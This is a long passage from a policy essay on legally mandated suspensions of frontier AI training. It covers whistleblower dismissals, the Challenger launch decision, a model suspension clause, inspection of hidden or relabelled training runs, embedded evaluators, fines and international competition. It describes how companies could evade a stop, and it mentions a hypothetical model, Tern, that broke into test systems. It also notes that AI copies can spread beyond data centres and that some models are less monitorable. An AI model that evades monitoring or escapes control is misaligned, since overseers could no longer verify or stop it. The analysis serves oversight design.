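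Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust, but gave no further details. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared that their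 former colleagues would now be afraid to speak openly.

Neither side has published the material in dispute, so an outsider can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. They may have broken one while trying to make the company safer, and the company may have enforced a genuine rule more strictly than usual. Three weeks earlier, Blumenthal's letter had cited a post by Korbak as saying that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models, but the timing proves little. No one has reported that the three opposed restarting a suspended run, so this isn't a documented override of a stop. The case matters to a suspension rule because outside assessors depend on employees to explain test results and point out what is missing, and employees who fear dismissal for a careless message will tell them less.

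OpenAI had a comparable dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher. By his account, relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he received a formal warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board after a major incident. He said that when the company later fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was not just getting another warning. OpenAI denied firing him for raising these concerns. Again, the company acted on its own judgment before anyone independent had examined its reasons.

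California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. METR is none of these, so a researcher who gave it the same information couldn't rely on this protection, even if the company had asked METR to investigate.

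### The night before Challenger

The best-documented example of managers reversing a technical recommendation is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching the next morning. They expected cold to stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and advised waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest previous launch. Overnight temperatures were forecast to fall well below freezing.

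NASA managers challenged this advice on a conference call, and Thiokol asked for a private break. During it, a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to launch without a vote from the engineers, and Thiokol sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

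The managers had a real argument, because O-rings had been damaged on warm flights as well as cold ones. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, later made a comparison that nobody had made that night and found heat damage on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. An engineer, Roger Boisjoly, testified that the managers had expected his side to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the company normally had to show that it was safe. A training rule that requires a stop only when tests have "shown" a crossing likewise puts the burden of proof on safety staff.

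Thiokol's four managers all faced pressure from the same customer, so requiring agreement from several of them added little protection. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard the engineers' original advice. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and a manager had waived it for six flights in a row. Each waiver probably looked reasonable on its own, since the previous flight had come back safely.

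### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A stop that needs no executive decision | Leaders refusing or delaying the stop | Weaken the test, or relabel the work |
| A named officer with independent authority | A chief executive lifting a stop alone | Appoint someone compliant, or withhold staff and information |
| Two-person restart approval | One person giving way to pressure | Choose a second person who depends on the first |
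| Written reasons sent to the regulator | A quiet reversal, or a new explanation afterwards | Have lawyers write something vague |
| Protection from dismissal | Leaders removing objectors during a dispute | Reassign them, or find another breach |
| Whistleblower channels | Managers hiding a result from the board or regulator | Let very few people see the result |
| Personal liability | Leaders treating a fine as a business expense | Delegate the decision and avoid learning the details |

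OpenAI already has much of what the first safeguard requires. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. A law could require the halt to begin when the trigger is met, without anyone having to decide. Halting output would interrupt RL, which depends on it, but engineers would need a separate way to stop pretraining, which doesn't use the model's output.

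A chief executive might accept a sharp, independent adviser but prefer someone less curious as an officer who can veto a training run, so the regulator should have to consent to the appointment. Even a strong candidate may have mixed motives. In 2024 Anthropic gave its post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, who had the standing to disagree with the chief executive but presumably also had a large financial stake in the company.

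Two-person approval also depends on the two people judging independently. If each would wrongly approve a restart one time in five, and they judge separately, both would do so one time in 25. If the second person always follows the first, the rate stays at one in five. Written reasons help because each person may have to defend them later. They help more if they include the objections of the staff who ran the test, since the senior NASA officials lacked that kind of information.

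Safety staff can't be completely protected from dismissal, since some will leak secrets or do poor work. Under American nuclear law, once an employee shows that raising a safety concern contributed to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. SB 53 has a similar test. But a court may take years to apply these tests, while a suspension lasts weeks, so employees also need quick temporary protection.

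Internal reporting channels work best when they bypass the person under suspicion. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" when AI insiders called for stronger whistleblower protection. Anthropic's policy is more detailed. Staff can report anonymously and choose among recipients, who must include a board member when the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which makes an inconvenient result harder to conceal. A law should add a direct route to the regulator, because even a board member may prefer to settle the matter privately.

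Another safeguard is to make executives personally liable. US law requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and one who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. Requiring AI executives to certify test results in a similar way would make them ask more questions. Liability for honest mistakes would probably make them ask fewer, because they would avoid learning anything that could later count against them. Liability should therefore apply only to executives who knowingly restart suspended work or hide a result.

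### Executive discretion and the nuclear exception

Executives have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision. In the earlier calculation, a third of suspensions stopped a model that had not crossed the threshold. An officer who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay might refuse every restart. Executives also answer to directors, shareholders and courts, and they can respond to facts that the rule's writers did not foresee. For example, a suspended model might be the best available tool for stopping an attack on a hospital network.

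Quick outside retests limit the harm from false alarms. An overcautious officer is a real problem, but the regulator can solve it by lifting the stop itself when a retest contradicts the first result. Accountability is a weaker argument for letting executives overrule a stop, because they answer mostly to people who lose money when training stops, and punishing them after a catastrophe wouldn't undo it. The possibility of unforeseen facts is a stronger argument, and a rule does need an exception for them, but the exception can be narrow.

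Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear plant operator may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. There must also be no immediately apparent way to provide adequate or equivalent protection within the rules. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, or someone more senior, must approve the action beforehand, so the decision can rest with qualified staff at the plant. The plant operator must still notify the NRC within one hour.

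Saving money, meeting demand for electricity and keeping up with another utility are not grounds for using the exception. A separate paragraph of the rule covers national security emergencies, but Congress or the president must establish the emergency, and the operator receives the national security objectives through the NRC. This would be a useful model for AI, where a chief executive could otherwise argue that competition with China justified almost any restart.

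An exception to an AI suspension would permit some uses of the suspended model, but hardly ever more training. A model that can already find the flaw in a hospital's network might help within the hour, whereas more training would usually take days or weeks to help. The exception could still become routine, as the waivers for the space shuttle's O-rings did. Each permission should therefore expire quickly, and the regulator should review a second request more strictly than the first.

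### A model clause

The following clause covers decisions inside the company. The conditions for a restart would apply as well.

1. When a test result meets the trigger, the staff in charge must stop the covered work. They need no one's permission, and no one in the company may order them to continue.
2. The company may dispute the result, but the work stays stopped until the regulator lifts the suspension in writing.
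3. The test, the trigger and the list of covered work stay as they were on the day of the test. Any work that changes the model's weights counts as training, whatever the company calls it.
4. The board appoints a safety officer with the regulator's consent. During a suspension, the company may not remove the officer or reduce the officer's pay, staff or access to information without that consent.
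5. The chief executive and the safety officer must both sign any request to restart and give their reasons. The staff who ran the test may attach objections, which the company must send unedited. If an outside retest contradicts the first result, the regulator may lift the suspension without a request.
6. The company may not punish anyone for honestly giving relevant information about the test or the stop to the safety officer, the board, the regulator or the appointed assessor. If it dismisses such a person during the suspension or the following year, an independent adjudicator must rule within 14 days. The person stays on the payroll until then, and the company must prove that it had another sufficient reason.
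7. In an emergency, the safety officer or a qualified deputy may allow a specific use of the model if it is immediately needed to protect the public and no lawful alternative is apparent. The company must tell the regulator within an hour. Permission ends after 24 hours unless the regulator extends it, and it never covers training. Commercial loss and a rival's progress are not emergencies.
8. A leader who knowingly orders suspended work to continue, or hides a result, is personally liable.

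Suppose the leak of two test systems comes to light on day 2, and the chief executive of Tern's developer concludes that the real score is 5, not 7, and wants to resume RL. Item 2 keeps the run stopped. The chief executive then asks the testers to delete the two leaked systems from the test, which item 3 forbids, and proposes to continue the run as "alignment training", which would still change the weights. The safety officer thinks 5 may well be the right score but won't sign before the retest. The chief executive asks the board to replace the officer, and the regulator refuses to consent.

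On day 5 an engineer sends the assessor logs suggesting that Tern had broken into one of the leaked systems by a method that didn't appear online, so it may not have relied on memory. The company dismisses her for breaking its rules on sensitive data. She may have broken them, since the logs could contain working attack code. Item 6 keeps her on the payroll while the adjudicator decides, and the assessor can ask her what the logs mean.

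If the retest gives a 5, the chief executive was right, and the company has lost eight days of training. If Tern scores 7 again, the clause has stopped a confident chief executive from wrongly restarting training. The clause offers less protection against what the chief executive may have done before day 1. Over the previous year, the company could have proposed only agreeable candidates for safety officer and filled the testing team with people who seldom questioned a low score. The regulator can refuse a candidate, but it can't easily tell whether the testers are trying hard enough.

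## Detecting breaches and enforcing the stop

On the first morning of Tern's suspension, a specialist confirms that RL has stopped. But the company could restart the run that evening, or may already have moved it to another building. Throughout the suspension, an inspector has to establish that the original run is still stopped, that nobody is training a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere, and that the work the rule permits is not disguised training.

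The original run is fairly easy to check, because the inspector knows which computers it used and where it saved its checkpoints. Copies are harder to find, because a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Relabelled training is also hard to spot in Tern's case, because an RL run looks much like a long test, except that RL uses the scores to change the weights.

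An inspector can require every permitted job to load the checkpoint as a read-only file, then recalculate the file's hash when the job ends. If it matches the hash from day 1, nobody has altered that file. But someone could still have trained a copy, or saved thousands of successful attacks from a "test" to train the next model on. The inspector also needs to know where the outputs went.

### Evidence that inspectors can collect now

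*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of 35 measures. A measure rated "high" faces no remaining technological hurdles, one rated "medium" needs significant work, and one rated "low" has no working prototype. The table gives the ratings for the measures most relevant to suspending training at a single company.

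| Evidence | Readiness in 2025 | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre inspections | High | Which chips are present and running | What the chips are computing |
| Whistleblowers | High | Hidden runs and false labels | A run that only a few loyal people know about |
| Auditors inside the company | Medium | Relabelled work and gaps in the records | Work on systems they can't see |
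| Monitoring software | Low | What kind of job each chip is doing | Jobs on computers where someone has tampered with the software |
| Monitoring built into chips | Low | How much training a chip has done | Older chips without the feature |

An inspector would naturally start with computing records. Suppose Tern's developer has 100,000 chips, which can supply 16.8 million chip-hours in a week. If the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, recorded only 16 million, the inspector has to explain the other 800,000. Repairs and idle time might account for them, but so could about 4,800 chips running all week. If Tern's RL run used 20,000 chips, those 4,800 would be enough to continue it at nearly a quarter of its old speed.

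The company keeps these logs, so it could give a training job a false label. Inspectors should compare the logs with records that someone else holds. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, and their cloud providers know how many chips each customer used and when, though usually not what the customer's code did. The providers aren't neutral either, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, may have no outside provider to ask.

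Power use is harder to falsify because the utility has its own meter. With cooling, a modern AI chip draws perhaps 1.5 kilowatts, so Tern's 20,000 chips would need about 30 megawatts. If their building contained nothing else, an inspector could easily see whether the load had fallen. But the company may use the idle chips to serve customers, and then the load would hardly change. A hidden run at a quarter of the old speed would need only 7.5 megawatts. On a one-gigawatt campus that is 0.75% of the load, too little to stand out from ordinary variation. Barnett and colleagues give their top rating to a broad category of data-centre monitoring that includes classifying work from outside measurements. That rating seems generous for a case like this.

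People may be the best source on relabelled work. If 20 engineers know about a hidden run and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The real figure could be much lower, since engineers who work together may all be afraid of the same manager. California's whistleblower law prohibits company policies against reporting a danger to the public, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. Rather than just wait for reports, inspectors should interview engineers separately about a random sample of jobs, asking what each job was for and who used its output. This would make a false label much harder to maintain.

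None of this helps much once a copy of the AI system has left the company. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple to shut down a system confined to data centres, but doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. The security check in the developer's first notice matters because a copy may already have left by the time an inspector arrives a week later.

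### What chips might prove later

Verification would be easier if chips kept their own records. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors would later sample chips and check that the training runs the developer reported could have produced those fingerprints. A company couldn't hide a large run without hiding many chips. This would detect relabelled work better than any power meter could, but nobody has yet built it into chips at scale.

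Locating chips is closer to practical use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in its communications with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software would help officials find smuggled chips, but Tern's developer could run forbidden training on chips that had never been moved illegally. A law written in 2027 should therefore rely on records, meters and people, and let the regulator add chip-based checks once they work.

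### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The auditors' "medium" rating is probably out of date, because two leading developers now have outside assessors working inside their companies. In his September essay, Amodei called such evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

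| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access? | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, using company laptops, offices and internal tools | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each group |
| Can the company block publication? | No | No, but it can request a delay |
| What can it redact? | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |
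| Can the evaluators stop a training run? | Neither company has announced such a power | Neither company has announced such a power |

The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives examples of Anthropic's categories: customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

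METR's assessment at Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators can find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI. An inspector checking a suspension would need the same kinds of evidence, but would have to answer a narrower question more urgently.

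The access changed what METR could conclude. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

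A finding like that could have stopped training under a "cannot rule out" trigger. METR published it on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned. At the pace METR estimates, AI time horizons would have roughly doubled in that time. Evaluators enforcing a suspension would have to report to the regulator within hours and write the public version afterwards.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This was a wider right than the October terms describe, perhaps because the work had begun in August. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, since publishing a faster way to train models would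 defeat the purpose of slowing down. But Anthropic also refused to give the full report to a committee of the UK Parliament. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's Pip White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR had itself disclosed these ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Its funding is less of a concern because it relies on donations, although it accepts free access and tokens from the companies it assesses. By contrast, Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026)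 notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Gyges's point about authority is the most damaging for a suspension. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic could end METR's access when it mattered most. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the main proposed remedy, AB 1, under which the state would choose the evaluators. A suspension law should also give the evaluators live access to the scheduler and storage systems, forbid the company to redact anything they send to the regulator, and pay them from a levy on all large developers.

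### SB 27 as a drafting exercise

SB 27 limits research computing and internal use across a whole company, but its drafters face the same problems of proof. Lifland and colleagues identify the weak points listed in the table below. One is the exemption for smaller models, which they want removed or revised. The other fixes in the table are possible answers to their criticisms.

| Weak point | How a company could exploit it | Repair |
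|---|---|---|
| Independent verification begins on 1 October 2028 | Misreport its computing for 18 months | Start verification with the cap, and let the regulator audit from that day |
| Each developer chooses how to measure computing power | Pick the method that gives the lowest research share | Prescribe one method for everyone |
| Models below 10^25 operations are exempt | Do its research with smaller, more efficient models | Remove the exemption, or cover any smaller model that matches a covered one on a set test |
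| Only spending on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion that brings a developer under the bill | Shift spending to smaller models and escape the bill | Count all spending on frontier AI research |
| Outside firms may use a new model for research at once | Let a startup do the research and then obtain the results | Count research that the developer commissions, funds or buys |
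| The limit on using a new model's output is somewhat vague | Claim that the model's help was minor | List the uses that break the rule |

The verification delay is the worst of these. Lexie White reports that independent evaluators would check the developers' monthly reports, but only after the first 18 months. Until then, the regulator would have no auditing power of its own. At METR's latest pace, models' time horizons could double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase, before anyone outside a company checked its figures. The state needs time to find and train evaluators, but starting with a few random checks would be far better than waiting until it has enough people to check everything.

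A developer's choice of measure can decide whether it complies. Suppose research is capped at 60% of computing power, and a company uses 70 of its 100 units for research and 30 for customers. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers. If the company serves customers with less precise numbers, trains with more precise ones, and counts every operation equally, customer work rises from 30 units to 60. The research share then falls from 70% to 70 ÷ 130, or about 54%, so the company complies without moving any chips to customer work. Counting chip-hours, with a fixed weight for each type of chip, would prevent this.

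Outsourced research is harder to regulate. A rule can cover a startup under contract to the developer, but it can't easily cover one that publishes a better training method for anyone to use. Drafters probably have to accept that gap. The gap is smaller for a mandatory suspension, because nobody outside the company should have the suspended model. But a suspension shares the exemption's problem. If the rule applied only above 10^25 operations, Tern's developer could train a smaller successor just below that threshold.

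### When a fine deters

A company that considers only money will obey a suspension if

qF > B,

where q is the chance that officials detect the breach and make the penalty stick, F is the fine, and B is what the company gains from the breach. Politico reports that fines under the AI Kill Switch Act could reach $20 million a day. A 30-day breach would then cost up to $600 million, and with a 50% chance of detection the fine would deter only gains below $300 million. A q of 50% is not pessimistic. If inspectors detect 70% of breaches and prosecutors prove 70% of those, q is 49%.

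The next table shows the same calculation for the maximum fines in four measures, assuming a single violation by a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Measure | Maximum fine | For a 30-day breach | Largest gain it deters if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $20 million a day | $600 million | $300 million |
| California SB 27 (bill) | $1 million a day, or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue a day if that is more | At least $30 million | At least $15 million |
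| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for later ones | $1 million | $500,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of global annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives New York's first-violation figure, and The Next Web reported the EU's in August 2026. Neither law forbids training past a trigger, so the table can only indicate how well fines of that size would work in a law that did. New York's fine would be trivial. California's SB 53 has the same $1 million limit for each violation, which may be enough to make a company publish a document but not leave a frontier model idle. SB 27 could be the strongest or one of the weakest, depending on the number legislators put in the blank. At 0.1% of revenue a day, the hypothetical company would owe $1.5 billion for 30 days, the same as in Europe.

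Nobody knows precisely how much a company would gain from a breach (B). If a month's lead over a rival were worth $1 billion, a fine of $20 million a day, or $600 million for the month, wouldn't deter the breach even if detection were certain. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, or about $67 million a day. Raising the chance to 90% would cut that to about $37 million a day, so spending on inspectors can substitute for very large fines. A daily fine also needs a high minimum, because a company caught on day 10 would owe only $200 million at the $20 million rate and might already have the checkpoint it wanted.

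The law can reduce B as well. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete models it had built with users' photos after misleading them about facial recognition. A court could similarly order a developer to seal and eventually destroy every checkpoint it had trained in breach of a suspension, along with any model trained on those checkpoints' outputs. The researchers would still remember what they had learned, but the developer couldn't sell the model or use it to build the next one, and those are probably the main reasons to cheat.

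The condition also assumes that the company can pay the fine and that its leaders care about the amount. A startup running out of money may risk a fine it could never pay, and a leader who expects the winner of the race to dominate the industry may regard any fine as small. The regulator therefore needs a way to stop the work physically. SB 27 would let the attorney general seek a court order as well as a fine. To enforce a suspension, the court should be able to order a cloud provider to switch off particular chips.

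### A fast order and a fair hearing

Even with an automatic suspension, officials need the power to issue an emergency order when a company refuses to stop, an inspector finds a hidden run, or an incident reveals a danger that no test covered. A lawsuit is too slow for this. Lexie White reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but the suit came in November, about four months after the break-in.

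Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would decide whether to order a stop after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Developers would have to build systems that can carry out such an order. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects opposition to this requirement because it is costly and existing systems may lack the necessary controls. The objection has some merit for models inside thousands of other companies' products, but little for a training run, which engineers already stop and restart when hardware fails.

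The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a poor use of such a power, partly because it was not published. If it rested on the Export Control Reform Act, as Just Security thought most likely, Anthropic also had few ways to contest it, because that law exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. A suspension law should include its own procedure for challenging orders in court and not depend on export controls.

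Coal mining is a better precedent. US federal law requires inspectors to stop surface mining immediately, without a prior hearing, if it puts the public in imminent danger. The operator can ask for temporary relief, and officials must answer within five days. The order lapses after 30 days unless officials have held a public hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1981 in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, reasoning that protecting public safety can justify acting first as long as a prompt hearing follows.

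An AI law could adopt nearly the same timetable:

1. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. It names the model, the work that must stop, the evidence and what would lift the order.
2. Within 24 hours the regulator gives the company its full reasons. Dangerous technical details go only to the court and to company staff and lawyers whom the court has cleared to see them.
3. The company may ask a judge for temporary relief at any time, and the judge rules within five days. The work stays stopped meanwhile.
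4. The order expires after 30 days unless the court has held a full hearing and extended it. If a test result also triggered a suspension, the suspension continues until the regulator approves a restart.

Judges are well equipped to decide whether the law covers a model, whether the testers followed the required procedure, and whether the score was recorded correctly. If the answer to any of these is no, the judge should be able to lift the stop. Judges are poorly equipped to decide whether Tern could break into a power company, so when the dispute concerns the model's ability, the judge should order a quick retest by an assessor neither side chose and keep the run stopped until the result arrives. This is harder on the company than on the regulator, but a court can later repay some of the cost of a wrongful stop, while it can't undo a theft or an attack that happened because training resumed.

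### Compensation and federal law

A company that loses weeks to a false alarm may demand compensation. The US Constitution requires it when the government takes private property for public use, and a very strict regulation can count as a taking. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and told courts to weigh the circumstances. Tern's 60-day suspension is about a sixteenth as long. A claim would probably fail unless the stop lasted for years or officials had singled out one company without good reason.

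A legislature could still choose to compensate developers for false alarms. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, 20,000 idle chips cost $1.44 million a day, and an eight-day false alarm costs about $11.5 million. At the 52 false threshold notices a year estimated earlier, compensation would total about $600 million a year. Spending that much public money would make officials reluctant to enforce the rule, and paying for every false alarm would remove developers' reason to fund better tests. It seems fairer for the regulator to pay for idle chips only for days past its own deadlines, using money from the levy on developers.

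For a state law, the larger legal risk is that Congress overrides it. The Senate negotiators' draft would do that, and if Congress passed it while a suspension under California law was in force, the state might have to let the run resume. The president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that California is regulating training in other states, since a company based in San Francisco may run its chips in Texas. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. It might still succeed, because the pork law governed what people could sell in California, while a suspension would govern work that might never leave a data centre in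 another state.

A federal suspension law would remove most of this uncertainty, but only if it came with a working regulator. If the law cancelled California's rule and gave officials only the power to block releases, no one would inspect training runs. Congress could avoid that by leaving state rules in force until a federal agency had its own evaluators, and by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rule afterwards.

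## Rivals and countries outside the rule

Even a perfectly enforced suspension would stop only the developers it covers. During Tern's 60-day stop, a foreign rival progressing at the pace METR measured would extend its models' time horizons by a factor of nearly 1.5. That rival might build an equally capable model with fewer precautions. Tern's developer might move its next training run abroad, and customers might switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and no regulator can recall. This is probably the most serious objection to a mandatory suspension, because it applies even if the tests are accurate and the officials are competent.

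Some critics distrust the people who make this argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, writes that it is mainly "industry-motivated actors" who have used the idea of an arms race with China, and that they did so to resist a federal data protection law and antitrust reforms. Such motives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the argument wrong.

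### What each reply depends on

One reply is that a law binds domestic rivals equally. A voluntary pause lets every competitor continue, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone. But a law binds rivals equally only if it covers every developer near the frontier, including new companies that fall below a revenue or spending limit. Even then the burden isn't quite equal, because the leading developer reaches the trigger first. If Tern's developer is two months ahead, its nearest rival can catch up during the stop. The rival must then stop at the same trigger, but it may restart sooner because the reviewers will already know which safeguards work.

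Supporters respond to concerns about foreign rivals by arguing that a lead is worth having only if someone uses it, and that safety is a good use. A longer lead gives more time for safety work.

- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.
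- The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Both estimates are old for this field, and they can't account for models that either side hasn't released. A six-month lead would also be a larger gap in capability now than it was then. At the latest pace METR has measured, the leader's time horizons would be about 3.2 times as long as its rival's, compared with a little less than twice as long at the pace of earlier years.

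Three 60-day suspensions in a row would last about six months, but they would probably not use up a six-month American lead over Chinese developers. Each suspension covers only one model and its related runs, so other American research would continue. Chinese developers also learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down too. But a thief who copied the leading developer's weights could end the lead in a day.

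Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as "substantial", and Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it benefits when its Chinese competitors can't buy chips. If it is right, firm export controls would let the United States suspend training for longer without losing its lead, while weak controls would shrink the lead even without a suspension.

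The time must also be useful. Defenders could use it to fix the kinds of security flaw that Tern found, before a less careful developer has a similar model. It's much less clear what six months would achieve for alignment.

A third reply is that a country that suspends its own training can more easily negotiate a suspension abroad. The history of nuclear testing only partly supports this. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but it declined, and he resumed testing after about 18 months. Kennedy's offer concerned tests that other countries could detect from far away, and both sides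 already wanted an agreement. A suspension of AI training is harder to observe, and nobody outside China's leadership knows how much China would give up for a deal.

### Moving abroad and downloading a model

A law can apply to a company wherever it trains its models. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe. The American export rules of October 2022 went further by restricting the help that US citizens and residents, wherever they worked, could give to advanced chipmaking in China. A federal suspension could similarly cover training anywhere in the world by American companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors. To escape it, a developer would have to give up its American staff, investors and customers, and find another source of chips.

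Inspecting a training run abroad is harder than claiming jurisdiction over it. OpenAI announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and an American inspector can't enter a building there without permission. A chip export licence could settle this in advance by requiring the buyer to admit inspectors. A US state has fewer options. A developer could move a training run from California to Texas in days, and California could then regulate it only through the company's business in the state.

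Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can continue its training, so a domestic law should require the official test before publication, though it can't control weights published abroad. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American systems by some months, so a downloadable equivalent of Tern might appear within a year of its suspension. The suspension would then have delayed the danger and given defenders time, but not prevented the danger. It probably wouldn't drive many customers to the open-weight models at first, because Tern was not yet on sale and its developer can keep selling older models.

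### When each stops only if the other does

A simple game shows what a rule has to change. Developers A and B can each stop or continue training. Each pair of invented scores below shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A does better by stopping too (4 against 3), because a lone leader still risks an accident. If B continues, A does better by continuing (1 against 0). So each prefers to stop only if the other does, and two developers who both want to stop may race because neither trusts the other. If p is the chance that B stops, A should stop when

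4p > 3p + 1(1 − p), or p > 50%.

Trust becomes harder with more rivals. If A has four rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the industry. A then does better by continuing whether or not B stops, so trusting B doesn't help. Verification and penalties can still change A's choice. If one side stops and the other cheats, verification might give the honest side an even chance of finding out early enough to resume, in which case both get 1. Alternatively, a penalty might impose a fixed average loss on anyone who continues, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it.

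| Rule | A stops if racing alone is worth 3 | A stops if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks or penalties | If p is above 50% | Never |
| 50% chance of detection in time to resume | If p is above 20% | If p is above 33% |
| Average penalty of 0.5 | If p is above 25% | Never |
| Average penalty of 1.5 | Always | Always |

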